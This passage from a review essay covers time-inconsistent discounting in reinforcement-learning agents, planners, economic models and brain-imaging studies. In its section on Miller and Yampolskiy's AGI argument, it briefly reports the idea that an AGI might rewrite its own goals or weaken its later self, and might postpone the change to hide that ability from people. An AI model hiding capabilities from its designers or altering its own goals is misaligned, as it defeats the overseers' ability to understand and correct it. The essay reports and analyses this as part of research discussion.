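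Schrittwieser and colleagues also cut the trained agent's search to a single simulation, so the network alone chose each move. The agent still played Atari games well, and extra simulations helped only a little, and not at all beyond about 100. The researchers suggest that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search". In Go, longer searches improved play much more. A fast policy can therefore be a weaker player than its planner without being more impatient. The gap between policy and planner also varies between robot control tasks. *MODIP* (2026) reports that a policy trained on a planner's behavior performed nearly as well as the full planner on two simulated walking and hopping tasks, while planning still helped in several harder ones.

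Expert iteration remains in use. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for instance, builds on it to train language models.

### Why the two parts agree

If the network's value estimates are exact, its estimate for a state equals the total discounted reward that the agent will collect from there. A search that looks H steps ahead adds the discounted rewards along the way to γ^H times the value of the state it reaches. The result is the same for every H, because H only changes how much of the total the agent calculates by search and how much it takes from the network.

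If a reward of 15 is three steps away and γ = 0.95, a search three steps deep values it at 15 × 0.95³ = 12.86. A search one step deep looks up the value of the next state, 15 × 0.95² = 13.54, and multiplies it by 0.95, which also gives 12.86. A fast policy that has learned to pick the highest-valued action makes the same choice without searching. Because all three discount exponentially with the same factor, adding the same delay to every reward doesn't change the choice.

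Combining slow and fast computation doesn't by itself produce a preference reversal. If the two parts have the same rewards, the same discount factor and accurate values, switching between them changes how long a decision takes but not which reward the agent prefers. For example, *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) describes a control agent that plans only some of the time. Its problem definition has a single discount factor, so switching gives no reason to expect reversals.

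Accurate values are the hardest of these conditions to meet. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) notes that search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough, and that AlphaZero has few independent results to learn them from. Each game provides a search result for every move but only one final score. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested the value estimates of an agent trained without its planner on the behavior of a much stronger policy. The agent greatly underestimated how well that policy would do and predicted nearly the same value for every attempt, apparently because it had never encountered such good actions. An agent trained with its planner made smaller errors.

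Such errors don't necessarily cause reversals. An agent that undervalues every reward by 20% still ranks them correctly. The risk is greater if the errors grow with distance, for instance because a network has learned about rewards a few steps away but not yet about those further off. Deeper search helps with this. According to *Look Before Leap* (2025), looking several steps ahead makes an agent less sensitive to errors in its value estimates, but more sensitive to errors in its model of the world.

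### A patient search with impatient values

Designers can break the agreement between the policy and the search by giving them different discount factors. The following example is an original calculation, not a result from these papers.

Suppose a search looks three steps ahead with γ = 0.95. For anything later, it relies on a network that learned its values with γ = 0.5. A reward t steps away then has the weight

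- 0.95^t if t is at most 3
- 0.95³ × 0.5^(t−3) if t is more than 3

The agent chooses between two doors, one leading to a reward of 10 and the other to a reward of 15 three steps later. The table also shows an agent with the two discount factors swapped.

| Steps until the 10 | Search 0.95, later values 0.5: value of 10 / value of 15 | Search 0.5, later values 0.95: value of 10 / value of 15 |
|---|---|---|
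| 5 | 2.14 / 0.40 | 1.13 / 1.45 |
| 3 | 8.57 / 1.61 | 1.25 / 1.61 |
| 2 | 9.03 / 3.22 | 2.50 / 1.69 |
| 1 | 9.50 / 6.43 | 5.00 / 1.78 |
| 0 | 10.00 / 12.86 | 10.00 / 1.88 |

From five steps away, the agent with the patient search prefers the reward of 10 to the later reward of 15. When the 10 is immediate, it prefers to wait for the 15. Its preference reverses toward patience, whereas an agent that adds up two exponential discount curves reverses toward impatience. This happens because the agent discounts the steps between the two rewards lightly when they fall inside the search and heavily when they fall outside it.

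Swapping the discount factors produces the usual reversal, in which the agent plans to wait for the 15 but takes the 10 once it is two steps away. The direction of the reversal therefore depends on which discount factor applies to the near future, so knowing that an agent has a patient part and an impatient part isn't enough to predict it.

A reversal toward patience can do harm when the agent has to commit early. In the corridor with the side room, the agent would normally set out expecting to take the 10 and end up with the 15. But if it has to commit five steps in advance, it picks the door to the 10 and can't go back. By the planner's discount factor, it has given up a reward worth 9.95 for one worth 7.74.

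Expert iteration could also train the reversal into the fast policy. The fast policy learns to copy the search's choice in each situation, so it would learn to pick the 10 from a distance and the 15 up close. An experimenter who then tested the fast policy alone would find the reversal, even though the mismatch between the search and its value estimates caused it.

Designers have practical reasons for using different discount factors. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes planners that use a smaller discount factor than the one their designers use to judge the results, because a model learned from limited data is unreliable far ahead. Intermediate factors work best, and the best factor rises as the model improves. If such a planner ended its search with values learned at the larger factor, it would resemble the agent in the right-hand column.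 A designer could also change the planner's discount factor after training without retraining the network.

### Three other ways to break the agreement

Some searches stop at a fixed depth without estimating what comes later. This is the sliding horizon again, equivalent to setting the later discount factor to zero. With a search three steps deep, the agent prefers the 15 when the 10 is immediate, but prefers the 10 when it is one to three steps away. From further away, both doors look worthless. *VPFlow* (2026) similarly notes that when a robot is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and no candidate path gets there within the planning horizon, the reward does not distinguish between the paths. If the agent breaks such ties with a well-trained fast policy, it will choose the 15 from far away, the 10 from closer, and the 15 again when the 10 is immediate.

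The standard remedy is to add a learned value where the search ends. *CarlHOI* (2026) does this for humanoid robots whose planner looks only 1.5 seconds ahead. A detour around a wall first takes the robot further from its goal, so without the learned value the planner might never choose it. The planner weights the learned value by γ^H, with the same γ of 0.97 as in the search.

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) compared planning with immediate costs only, with learned values only, and with both. Planning with costs alone worked better as the horizon got longer, but many agents that started facing the wrong way drove around at random and never recovered. Planning with values alone was unstable. Only agents that planned with both behaved reasonably across different horizons.

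The search and the network may also use different rewards. Suppose the network was trained with a bonus of 4 for reaching the smaller reward, perhaps to speed up learning, while the search uses the true rewards. Both use γ = 0.95, and the search again looks three steps ahead. From five steps away, the agent relies on the network, which values the smaller reward at 14 × 0.95⁵ = 10.83 and the larger one at 15 × 0.95⁸ = 9.95. When the smaller reward is immediate, the search values it at 10 and the larger one at 12.86. The agent therefore switches from the smaller reward to the larger one, even though the network and the search have the same discount factor.

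*Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) guards against both kinds of mismatch. It trains the network with a reward equal to the negative of the planner's cost, so the two measure the same thing on the same scale. It also applies the planner's discount factor to the learned value, so the value is consistent with the costs inside the search.

Finally, the fast policy may be out of date. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (2020) shows that AlphaZero's search approximately maximizes value minus a penalty for departing from the network's policy. This penalty is much like a control cost, except that it shrinks as the search runs more simulations. Suppose the network still favors the 10 because of its early training, and choosing the 15 incurs a penalty worth 2. With γ = 0.95, the 15 is worth 2.86 more than an immediate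 10, so the agent picks the 15. If both rewards are ten steps further off, discounting shrinks the difference to 1.71 but leaves the penalty at 2, so the agent picks the 10.

This last kind of reversal should fade with training, as the network learns to imitate the search and the penalty for choosing the 15 falls. How long that takes depends on how quickly each part gets new information:

- In AlphaZero, the search provides a target for the policy at every move, but the value estimate has to wait for the end of the game, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) explains.
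- *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains a policy to imitate a planner but keeps some of the planner's older choices as targets, because planning again for every training example would take too long.
- In the robot-control agents of *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), the planner uses the latest value network, while the training targets come from a copy that changes more slowly.

A version of MuZero called Reanalyze reduces the delay by searching old games again with the latest network.

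### A greenhouse with mismatched parts

*Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (Van Laatum, Msaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose two parts weight the future differently. The controller adjusts the heating, lighting, ventilation and carbon dioxide in a simulated tomato greenhouse every five minutes. Its reward rises with fruit growth and falls with energy use, carbon dioxide use and unsuitable conditions.

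The fast policy was trained with γ = 0.995 per five-minute step, so growth a day later had only about 24% of the weight of immediate growth. Van Laatum and colleagues would have preferred not to discount, since they assume that a kilogram of tomatoes is worth the same whenever it is harvested, but training is unstable without discounting. The planner doesn't discount, but it looks only one hour ahead because longer predictions take too much computing time, so the fast policy has the longer effective horizon.

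Over 25 test days, the planner alone earned an average of €0.063 per square meter from tomatoes, compared with €0.222 for the fast policy. It may have kept its costs and penalties down by closing the screens, which also blocked light the plants needed.

The combined controller first simulates what the fast policy would do over the next hour. The planner then searches for a better plan that leaves the greenhouse in nearly the same state. The controller scores both plans over that hour, without discounting, and carries out the first action of the better one. It earned as much from tomatoes as the fast policy and spent 27% less on heating. Its overall score, which includes costs and penalties, was 54% higher than the fast policy's and 80% higher than the planner's.

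Control often passed between the fast policy and the planner. On the day that van Laatum and colleagues examined most closely, the fast policy's plan won for much of the daytime, which they attribute to its longer foresight. But the comparison covers only one hour. The planner could also have chosen the fast policy's plan, so it would never have lost if it had always found the best plan. The handovers therefore seem to come mainly from the planner stopping its calculation early. Van Laatum and colleagues mention this as a partial explanation, since they had loosened the planner's accuracy settings to save time.

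They leave the effect of the discount factor to further research. They measured total reward and not whether the controller kept to its plans, so their results don't show whether it ever reversed a preference.

### Experiments on search depth and discounting

Several recent experiments change the planner's depth without changing the network. *HaM-World* (2026) did this on four simulated control tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the agent did 8.8% to 85.8% worse on three of the tasks than at its normal depth of 6. In *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025), by contrast, a robot arm did better the further it looked ahead, starting from a depth of zero, where it used the policy alone.

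With exact values and an exact model, depth would make no difference. The robot arm's improvement suggests that search corrected errors in the learned values, while the losses in *HaM-World* probably come from model errors that build up over long predictions. Depth can also affect training. When *Soft MPCritic* (2026) cut the planning horizon from 20 steps to 5, the agent learned more slowly but still performed well in the end.

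Fewer experiments change the discount factor. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an ordinary planner with one that also values information, using factors from 0.9 to 1. At 0.9, the two behaved the same on tasks that required several observations, because neither looked far enough ahead to benefit from the extra information. At 0.99, the information-seeking planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on one task and 22 on another. But these agents had no separately trained policy with its own discount factor.

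*Discounting and Drug Seeking in Biological Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to testing a choice between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. A simulated agent with several levels of control could take a drug immediately and be punished afterward, or get a better natural reward one step later. The agent was more impulsive when its lower levels were in control. However, the levels aren't a policy and a search, and the experiment used only one pair of delays, so it shows impatience but not a preference reversal.

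None of these experiments ran the common-delay test, so they don't show whether trained agents of this kind reverse their preferences in practice. A test would need only a small environment with two doors and a network trained at a known discount factor. The experimenter could vary the planner's discount factor and depth separately, without further training. If the mismatch between discount factors causes the reversal, each extra step of search should make the agent switch one step earlier. For example, with a four-step search, the agent with the patient planner would switch to the 15 when the 10 is one step away. With an eight-step search, it would already prefer the 15 when the 10 is five steps away. If the discount factors match and the values are accurate, the agent should not switch at any depth.

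## Agents that foresee their own reversals

An agent that foresees that its preferences will reverse can plan around its later choices or try to change them, while one that doesn't will make plans that it won't carry out.

### Two walks past a donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes two people, Alice and Beth, looking for somewhere to eat. Both discount hyperbolically, and both initially prefer a vegetarian café to a donut shop. Alice takes the shortest path to the café, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. Beth takes a longer path that avoids the shop and reaches the café.

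Alice is naive, like the procrastinating agent. Beth is sophisticated, meaning it correctly predicts its later selves' preferences and plans around them.

In the model, Alice and Beth differ only in how they predict their own later choices. Suppose each is thinking about a choice she will make five steps from now. Alice assumes that she will then weigh the options as she does today, with five steps of delay added to each. Beth assumes that she will weigh them with no delay added. Both actually choose without the added delay, so only Beth's prediction is right.

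Each restaurant in the model gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so an option can be tempting and still be bad overall. For illustration, let donuts be worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, and let the café be worth 6 both times. With k = 1, and the café three steps further away than the shop, Alice's values are:

| Steps to the donut shop | Value of donuts | Value of the café |
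|---|---|---|
| 6 (start) | 0.68 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.30 | 1.61 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.86 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.20 |

Alice heads for the café and changes her mind one step from the shop. Beth predicts that she would do the same, so she values the short path at 0.68. If the longer path takes 11 steps, she values it at 0.96 and takes it.

Evans and colleagues also place a second donut shop slightly closer to the start. If the longer path were closed and this shop were five steps away, Beth would go straight there, because donuts in five steps are worth 0.81. She would then give in sooner because of her foresight. But if the café's two rewards were worth 9 each instead of 6, she would correctly predict that she could walk past the donuts, and she would take the short path.

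The agents in Peysakhovich's grid world also walked around a donut, but they did so to avoid a control cost. Beth has only one system and does not resist any temptation along the way.

### What naivety can cost

*Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a task as a graph whose nodes are stages of progress and whose edges are steps, each with a cost. At every node, the agent chooses the path to the goal with the lowest total cost, counting the next step at full cost and multiplying the cost of all later steps by β, a number between 0 and 1. It takes one step and then recalculates. The agent is naive because it expects to follow the rest of the path it has chosen.

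In one of their examples, β is ½ and there are three routes. The second and third share their first step.

| Cost of each step | Real total | Apparent cost at the start | Apparent cost after the shared step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 | – |
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 | 12 |
| 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 | 10 |

The agent sets out on the second route, switches to the third, and spends 26 when it could have spent 20.

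Procrastination can cost much more. Kleinberg and Oren adapt a story by the economist George Akerlof, who put off mailing a package day after day. In their harshest version, waiting is free but the task gets more expensive every day. Suppose the cost starts at 1 and rises by half each day, β is again ½, and the deadline is day 5:

| Day | Cost of doing the task now | Apparent cost of doing it tomorrow |
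|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.69 |
| 3 | 3.38 | 2.53 |
| 4 | 5.06 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 7.59 | – |

Acting tomorrow always looks less costly to the agent than acting today, so it waits until the deadline, when the cost is 7.59 times the lowest possible. With a deadline on day 10, the cost would be about 58 times the lowest possible.

Kleinberg and Oren prove that the waste can grow exponentially with a graph's size only if the graph contains a structure of this kind, which they call a fan. A fan is a row of k nodes, each linked to its neighbors and to one shared node, like the days in the table and the finished task. Finding the fan may require merging some connected nodes and ignoring others. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (Tang, Teng and colleagues, 2014) gives the exact limit. If a graph contains no fan with k nodes in its row, the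 agent uses at most (1/β)^(k−2) times the minimum effort. The example has only six days, so it contains no fan with seven nodes in its row, and the limit is 2⁵ = 32. The agent would come close to that limit if the effort the task required almost doubled each day.

Kleinberg and Oren consider only naive agents, but we can work out what a sophisticated agent would do by reasoning backward from the deadline. On day 4 it would wait. On day 3 it would therefore compare 3.38 now with half of the 7.59 for day 5, or 3.80, and do the task. On day 2 it would wait for day 3. On day 1 it would compare 1.50 now with half of the 3.38 for day 3, or 1.69, and do the task. On day 0 it would therefore wait, then do the task on day 1 at 1.50.

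A sophisticated agent in this model incurs a total cost of at most 1/β times the minimum, however large the graph. The proof works backward from the goal, assuming at each node that the limit holds at every later node. If the agent takes the first step of a lowest-cost path, the actual cost of the remaining journey is at most 1/β times the minimum from that point. The agent multiplies future costs by β, which cancels the factor of 1/β, so the total cost it perceives is no more than the minimum. It may choose a different first step if the perceived total is lower still. Since the perceived total is always at least β times the actual total, the actual total is at most 1/β times the minimum.

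Within that limit, foresight doesn't always help. In the three-route example, a sophisticated agent knows that it would abandon the second route, so it compares the first, at 18, with the third, at 17, and chooses the third. It isn't surprised by the result, but it still spends 26, as the naive agent does.

Economists have found similar limits to foresight in models of saving. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Laibson showed that sophisticated agents with quasi-hyperbolic preferences save less than exponential discounters do. Krusell and Smith found that the game between such an agent's present and future selves can have a continuum of equilibria, so the agent may have difficulty predicting its later choices. Researchers still use equilibria as a benchmark. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026), for example, judges learned investment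 policies under hyperbolic discounting by how close they come to the equilibrium.

### Removing options

A naive agent can benefit from having fewer options, whereas a time-consistent one never does. Kleinberg and Oren imagine a student who must complete two projects during a three-week course. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing is worth 16, and β is ½, so she always values the reward at 8.

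In the first week, she plans to rest and then do one project in each remaining week, which appears to cost 1 + ½(4 + 4) = 5. In the second week, doing one project now and the other later appears to cost 4 + 2 = 6, while leaving both for the last week appears to cost 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she rests again. In the third week, doing both projects would cost 9, which is more than 8, so she drops the course.

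Now suppose the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week. This removes the option of resting twice. The student does one project in the second week, because 6 is less than 8, and the other in the third. (A sophisticated student wouldn't need this deadline. She would know that resting twice leads to dropping out, so she would do a project in the second week anyway.)

Tang and colleagues prove that finding the right options to remove is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. They prove the same for finding the smallest set of intermediate rewards that would get the agent to the goal. Predicting the agent is easier. Kleinberg and Oren show that as β varies from 0 to 1, the agent takes at most as many different paths as the graph has edges.

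*Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) points out that most of this research ignores ordinary exponential discounting. In the paper's model, an agent builds up progress toward a goal by a deadline. Exponential discounting alone never makes the agent quit partway, but if the agent is also present-biased, steeper exponential discounting makes quitting more likely. The paper also shows that someone who sets the agent's goal can exploit its naivety. A slightly too ambitious goal may get more work out of the agent than an achievable one, and the agent quits before anyone has to pay the reward.

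### Learning to precommit

The student needed an instructor to remove an option, but an agent can also remove one itself. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) studied how an agent might learn to precommit. Their simulated agent starts in state P, where it chooses between states C and N. State C offers a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger one later, while state N offers only the larger, later reward. The agent reaches either state after the same delay. It precommits if it chooses N even though it would take the smaller reward if it were in C.

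They compared four learning models, each of which discounts hyperbolically in at least some situations:

- The first subtracts a fixed amount from a reward's value for each step of delay, and sets that amount using the agent's average reward.
- The second also uses the average reward, but in a formula that produces a hyperbola from step to step.
- The third treats a long wait as a single state and applies the hyperbolic formula to the whole wait.
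- The fourth is the parallel model, in which many exponential learners each keep their own values.

Only the parallel model precommitted. In the main simulation, the agent chose in state C between a reward of 10 after one step and a reward of 50 after 50 steps, and it took the smaller reward about five times as often as the larger one. In state P, 100 steps before that choice, it could either go on to C or precommit by entering state N, and it chose N 2.3 times as often as C.

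The other three models fail because they store one number for each state. Suppose the agent prefers the smaller reward when it is in C. C then has a higher value than N, since N offers only the larger reward. Moving back to P adds the same delay to both. As long as discounting preserves the order of the two values, C still has the higher value from P.

Parallel learners avoid this because they store several numbers. Suppose an agent has just two learners, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.95, and always takes the 10 in C when faced with the earlier choice between 10 immediately and 15 three steps later.

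| | Value of C on arrival | Value of N on arrival | Value of C five steps earlier | Value of N five steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 10.00 | 1.88 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| γ = 0.95 | 10.00 | 12.86 | 7.74 | 9.95 |
| Average | 10.00 | 7.37 | 4.03 | 5.00 |

As in the earlier agent that added two discount curves, the delay removes almost all of the impatient learner's contribution, so the average now favors N.

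One of several predictions from the simulations is that an agent should be keener to precommit when the larger reward is very large and very late. For example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 values both 15 in two steps and 100 in 19 steps at 5, so it prefers an immediate 10 to either of them equally strongly. Ten steps before the 10 becomes available, however, the agent values the 15 only 1.3 times as much as the 10, but the 100 3.7 times as much.

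Agents should also be more willing to precommit when the choice is further away, as Rachlin and Green found with pigeons. If the delay is short, agents that discount more steeply precommit less, because the smaller reward still tempts them. They precommit more if the delay is long, because a steep hyperbola flattens quickly and the two rewards then differ mainly in size.

Whether an agent precommits can depend on the tail of its discount curve. An agent with 1,000 learners precommitted, but one with 100 did not, although their curves looked almost the same. The most patient learner had a discount factor of 0.999 in the larger agent and 0.99 in the smaller one. Raising that learner's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 was enough to make the smaller agent precommit. Over long delays, a single very patient learner can account for much of the value that remains after discounting. A hyperbola fitted to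 an agent's choices over short delays may therefore be a poor predictor of whether it will precommit.

### Does precommitment need insight?

The parallel agent learns that C is worth less than N by repeatedly entering C and taking the smaller reward, without ever reasoning about its own impulsiveness. Ainslie's pigeons could have learned in the same way. In their 2012 review, Kurth-Nelson and Redish consider it unknown how far precommitment requires an explicit understanding of one's future impulses, though some researchers assume that it does.

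The simulation shows that explicit understanding isn't necessary in principle, as long as the agent learns from what it actually does. Some standard learning methods instead assume that the agent will take the best available action next. If each learner assumed this and judged the best action by its own values, the patient learners would expect to get the larger reward from C. Every learner would then value C at least as highly as N, so the agent would be naive and have no reason to precommit, no matter how often it gave in.

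Evidence from people is limited. *Restricting Temptations* notes that theoretical models predict that people who have learned about their own self-control will precommit. It found that individual differences in self-control were related to brain activity during precommitment, but left the learning itself to future work. People may also have reasons to precommit other than fear of giving in. The willpower account assumes a gap between the rewards people choose to wait for and those they obtain, but *Conquering the inner couch potato* found no significant gap. A simpler model also fitted people's choices as well as one based on willpower.

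*Frontopolar theta oscillations link metacognition with prospective decision making* describes a task that could be used to test directly whether people who precommit have predicted a reversal. People could commit to receiving, say, 10 Swiss francs in 68 days, or postpone the decision. Those who postponed got an email 28 days later offering a choice between, for example, 7 francs that day and 10 francs in another 40 days. For the test, researchers would need to ask people at the start what they expected to choose.

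An agent that faces a choice for the first time can't have learned from repetition, so its planner would have to predict the reversal by simulating the fast policy wherever that policy will be in control. In the earlier example, γ = 0.95 and the planner hands over control one step before the reward of 10. A naive planner assumes that it will make every choice itself, so five steps away it expects a reward worth 9.95 and would give up nothing to prevent the handover. A sophisticated planner simulates the handover and expects only 7.74, so it would give up as much as 2.21 to prevent it.

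### An agent that can't trust its later self

Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, apply these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with broad, human-like abilities. They argue that a rational AGI might well be time-inconsistent. Economists usually call an agent rational if, at any given moment, it can rank all its options consistently and chooses the highest-ranked one. This definition doesn't require exponential discounting, which economists adopted largely because it is easy to work with. An AGI that isn't time-consistent can't rely on its later self to carry out its plans, so it must treat that self almost as a different agent with its own goals.

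In their example, an agent with k = 1 will choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, it values the 16 at 8 and the 30 at 10, so it wants its later self to wait. On Tuesday, it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16.

Miller and Yampolskiy's least convincing premise is that an AGI whose preferences emerge unpredictably would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent because most discount functions are. The number of possible functions doesn't determine how likely training is to produce each one. Many training methods multiply future value by a fixed discount factor, which favors exponential discounting from the start. Their claim also applies only to functions that depend solely on delay, which excludes agents that keep their original discount weights, like Lattimore and Hutter's. A better reason to expect inconsistency is that designers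 may combine parts with different discount factors, or that an AGI may copy human preferences, which Miller and Yampolskiy also mention.

The example assumes that the agent cannot borrow. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a given interest rate will discount money exponentially. If interest is below 87.5% a day, the agent on Tuesday should choose the 30, borrow against it and have more than 16 to spend immediately. It might still spend the money sooner than it had planned on Monday, so borrowing removes this reversal without making the agent time-consistent.

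The argument also assumes that the agent is sophisticated. A naive AGI would wrongly trust its later self. Designers could not fully predict either kind, but only the sophisticated one has a motive to restrict or alter its later self.

### What each remedy gives up

The most direct remedy is for the agent to bind itself, as it does by choosing N, but then it can't respond to anything it learns later. In the example with two learners, binding itself five steps ahead raises the value of the agent's prospects from 4.03 to 5.00. But if the 15 might disappear, a bound agent could end up with nothing. When the chance of this is more than about a fifth, the agent does better by staying free and taking the 10.

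Miller and Yampolskiy suggest a more drastic form of binding, in which an AGI reduces its later self's intelligence or access to information. The later self might then follow the original plan because it knows that its past self was better at making decisions. They acknowledge that this is dangerous, since the weakened agent may make poor decisions. The method also fails if the later self could face more situations than the earlier self can give instructions for.

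Pitis's N-step commitment, in which the agent resets its weights every N steps, binds it for a limited time. The procrastinating agent then plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. From Pitis's rewards and discount factors, we can calculate what this is worth by the standards of the first day:

| Days between resets | Value on the first day |
|---|---|
| 1 (no commitment) | 1.00 |
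| 2 | 2.09 |
| 5 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 | 3.19 |
| Never resets | 3.20 |

When resets are nine or more days apart, the agent does better than it would by working every day, which is worth 3.00. Longer commitments add little, because the agent's preferences on the first day put almost no weight on the distant future.

In return, the agent risks a reversal at every reset. In the earlier choice between 10 and 15, with the two parts weighted equally, the agent takes the 10 only if its last reset came when the 10 was immediate or one step away. If it resets every ten steps and the timing is random, it will abandon its plan in a fifth of cases.

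An agent could instead follow its earlier plan indefinitely, even when it would now prefer something else. Pitis calls this a dictatorship of the first period, because the preferences at the start decide everything that follows. If the agent runs forever, a limited number of early selves would still decide the outcome even if it planned once for all its later selves and gave each one's preferences some weight. This is because the weights can add up to a finite total only if they eventually become tiny.

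Finally, the agent could change its own preferences. In Miller and Yampolskiy's version, an agent that discounts by 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay, switches to

1 / (1 + t + m)

where m is the time since the change. If it does this on Monday, then on Tuesday m is 1. It values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, exactly as it did on Monday, so it waits. This is the same solution as Lattimore and Hutter's, except that the agent applies it to itself.

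An agent that changes its preferences can respond to new information more freely than one that binds itself or follows a fixed list of actions. Suppose it learns on Tuesday that the later reward has shrunk from 30 to 20. By its Monday weights, the 20 is worth 6.67 and the 16 is worth 8, so it takes the 16. An agent that had bound itself to wait would get the 20, even though it is worth less by the Monday weights.

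But the agent must be able to rewrite its own goals, and its designers may have good reason to prevent that. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an AGI might postpone the change to hide this ability from people. The agent also needs a reliable measure of elapsed time. They worry about clocks slowing near black holes or close to the speed of light, but an ordinary restart could cause the same problem. If the restart sets m back to zero on Tuesday morning, the agent takes the 16.

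## Where the division into fast and slow systems breaks down

The picture of an impatient fast system and a patient slow one combines four claims:

- The agent has two decision systems.
- One of them reacts quickly and the other plans.
- The quick one is less patient.
- Conflict between the two causes preference reversals.

Each of the four claims needs its own evidence. AlphaZero has a fast policy and a planner, but both give delayed rewards the same weight. In the tomato greenhouse, the fast policy had the longer effective horizon. And an agent with one hyperbolic discount curve reverses its preferences without a second system. Most of the evidence on whether the four claims are true together is about people.

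### One value signal or two

*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) describes two brain-imaging experiments that seem to show separate systems for immediate and delayed rewards. The idea came from quasi-hyperbolic discounting: one brain system might supply the extra weight on immediate rewards while another did the steady discounting. In the earlier experiment, from 2004, 14 people chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger sum paid at least two weeks after it. The sums ranged from $5 to $40, and the delays from zero to six weeks.

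Several regions that respond to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one of the options was money the same day. The lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, which researchers associate with deliberate reasoning, were active whatever the delays. When people turned down money that day for a larger sum later, these deliberative regions were more active than the reward regions. The 2007 experiment extended the work to thirsty people choosing between amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks. *What Do I Want and When Do I Want It* also reports more activity in the reward regions when one option was money the same day.

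Glimcher, Kable and Louie (2007), in *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*, object that a single system would produce the same contrast. Suppose one region tracks how much a person values the options, and the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per day. To that person, $20 in two weeks is worth only $11.76 today, so the region will be more active when one of the options is immediate. The 2004 analysis adjusted for value but assumed that everyone discounted at a constant 7.5% a week. At that rate, $20 in two weeks is worth about $17, so the adjustment would miss much of the drop in value for a steep hyperbolic discounter.

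Glimcher and colleagues argue that the critical test is whether any brain region discounts faster than the person does. They had ten people make 576 to 720 choices each between $20 immediately and a larger sum after six hours to six months. To make the delays real, they paid out some of the choices through a debit card on the chosen date. They fitted a hyperbola to each person's choices to estimate a discount rate, k. The most impatient person's k was more than ten times the most patient person's.

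Activity in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex followed each person's own discount curve. No region's activity matched a steeper or shallower curve better. These same areas were identified as the impatient system in the 2004 experiment.

Later evidence mostly supports a single value signal. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, which pools many imaging experiments, found that the regions active when people choose a smaller, sooner reward are largely the same as those that track subjective value. It found no region consistently active when people chose the larger, later reward, although the experiments may have been too small or too varied to reveal one.

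One result supports the idea that the brain treats immediate rewards differently from delayed ones. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, part of the medial prefrontal cortex responded more when people won money immediately than when they won it with a delay, but its response did not differ reliably between delays of 10 and 100 days. A hyperbolic discount curve with k below 0.08 per day falls further between day 10 and day 100 than in the first ten days, so a region that tracked such a curve should have responded differently to the two delays. However, the larger prize was only €1, and people may not care much how soon they receive a euro.

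Even clear evidence for a single signal wouldn't rule out two systems. If a fast policy and a planner add their values together, a region involved in the final choice would show the sum, which follows one curve. Glimcher and colleagues' results count against the view that *these* regions are the separate systems. Finding two separate regions wouldn't show that one of them plans, either, because none of these experiments measured planning.

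### As soon as possible

Glimcher and colleagues' second experiment casts doubt on whether people reverse their preferences at all. A new group made the same kind of choices, but the experimenters added 60 days to every option in half of the set-ups. In those set-ups, the earliest reward was $20 or more, paid after 60 days, and the alternatives were paid up to 120 days later.

People were no more willing to wait at that distance, although an ordinary hyperbola is much flatter there and implies that they should have been. The curve that described each person's immediate choices also described the delayed ones, as long as the delay was counted from the earliest reward on offer instead of from the present. The table compares the two ways of counting for a person with k = 0.01 per day.

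| Choice | Delay counted from today: value of $20 / value of $30 | Delay counted from the earliest reward: value of $20 / value of $30 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 today or $30 in 60 days | 20.00 / 18.75 | 20.00 / 18.75 |
| $20 in 60 days or $30 in 120 days | 12.50 / 13.64 | 20.00 / 18.75 |

Only the person in the middle column reverses. The other wants the money as soon as possible, whether the earliest payment is today or in two months. Dual-system models don't predict this, because an impatient system that responds to immediate rewards should have little influence when nothing is available for 60 days.

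The rule can produce circular preferences, which the experiment didn't test. With k = 0.01, a person who follows it prefers $20 today to $31 in 60 days, and $31 in 60 days to $48 in 120 days, but prefers $48 in 120 days to $20 today. This person has no stable ranking of the three options, even though they pass the common-delay test on every pair.

Brain activity was much lower when every option was at least 60 days away, even though the choices followed the same curve. Glimcher and colleagues suggest that a later stage of processing divides each option's signal by a weighted total of all the signals. A delay that shrinks both signals by the same fraction also shrinks the total, so the comparison hardly changes.

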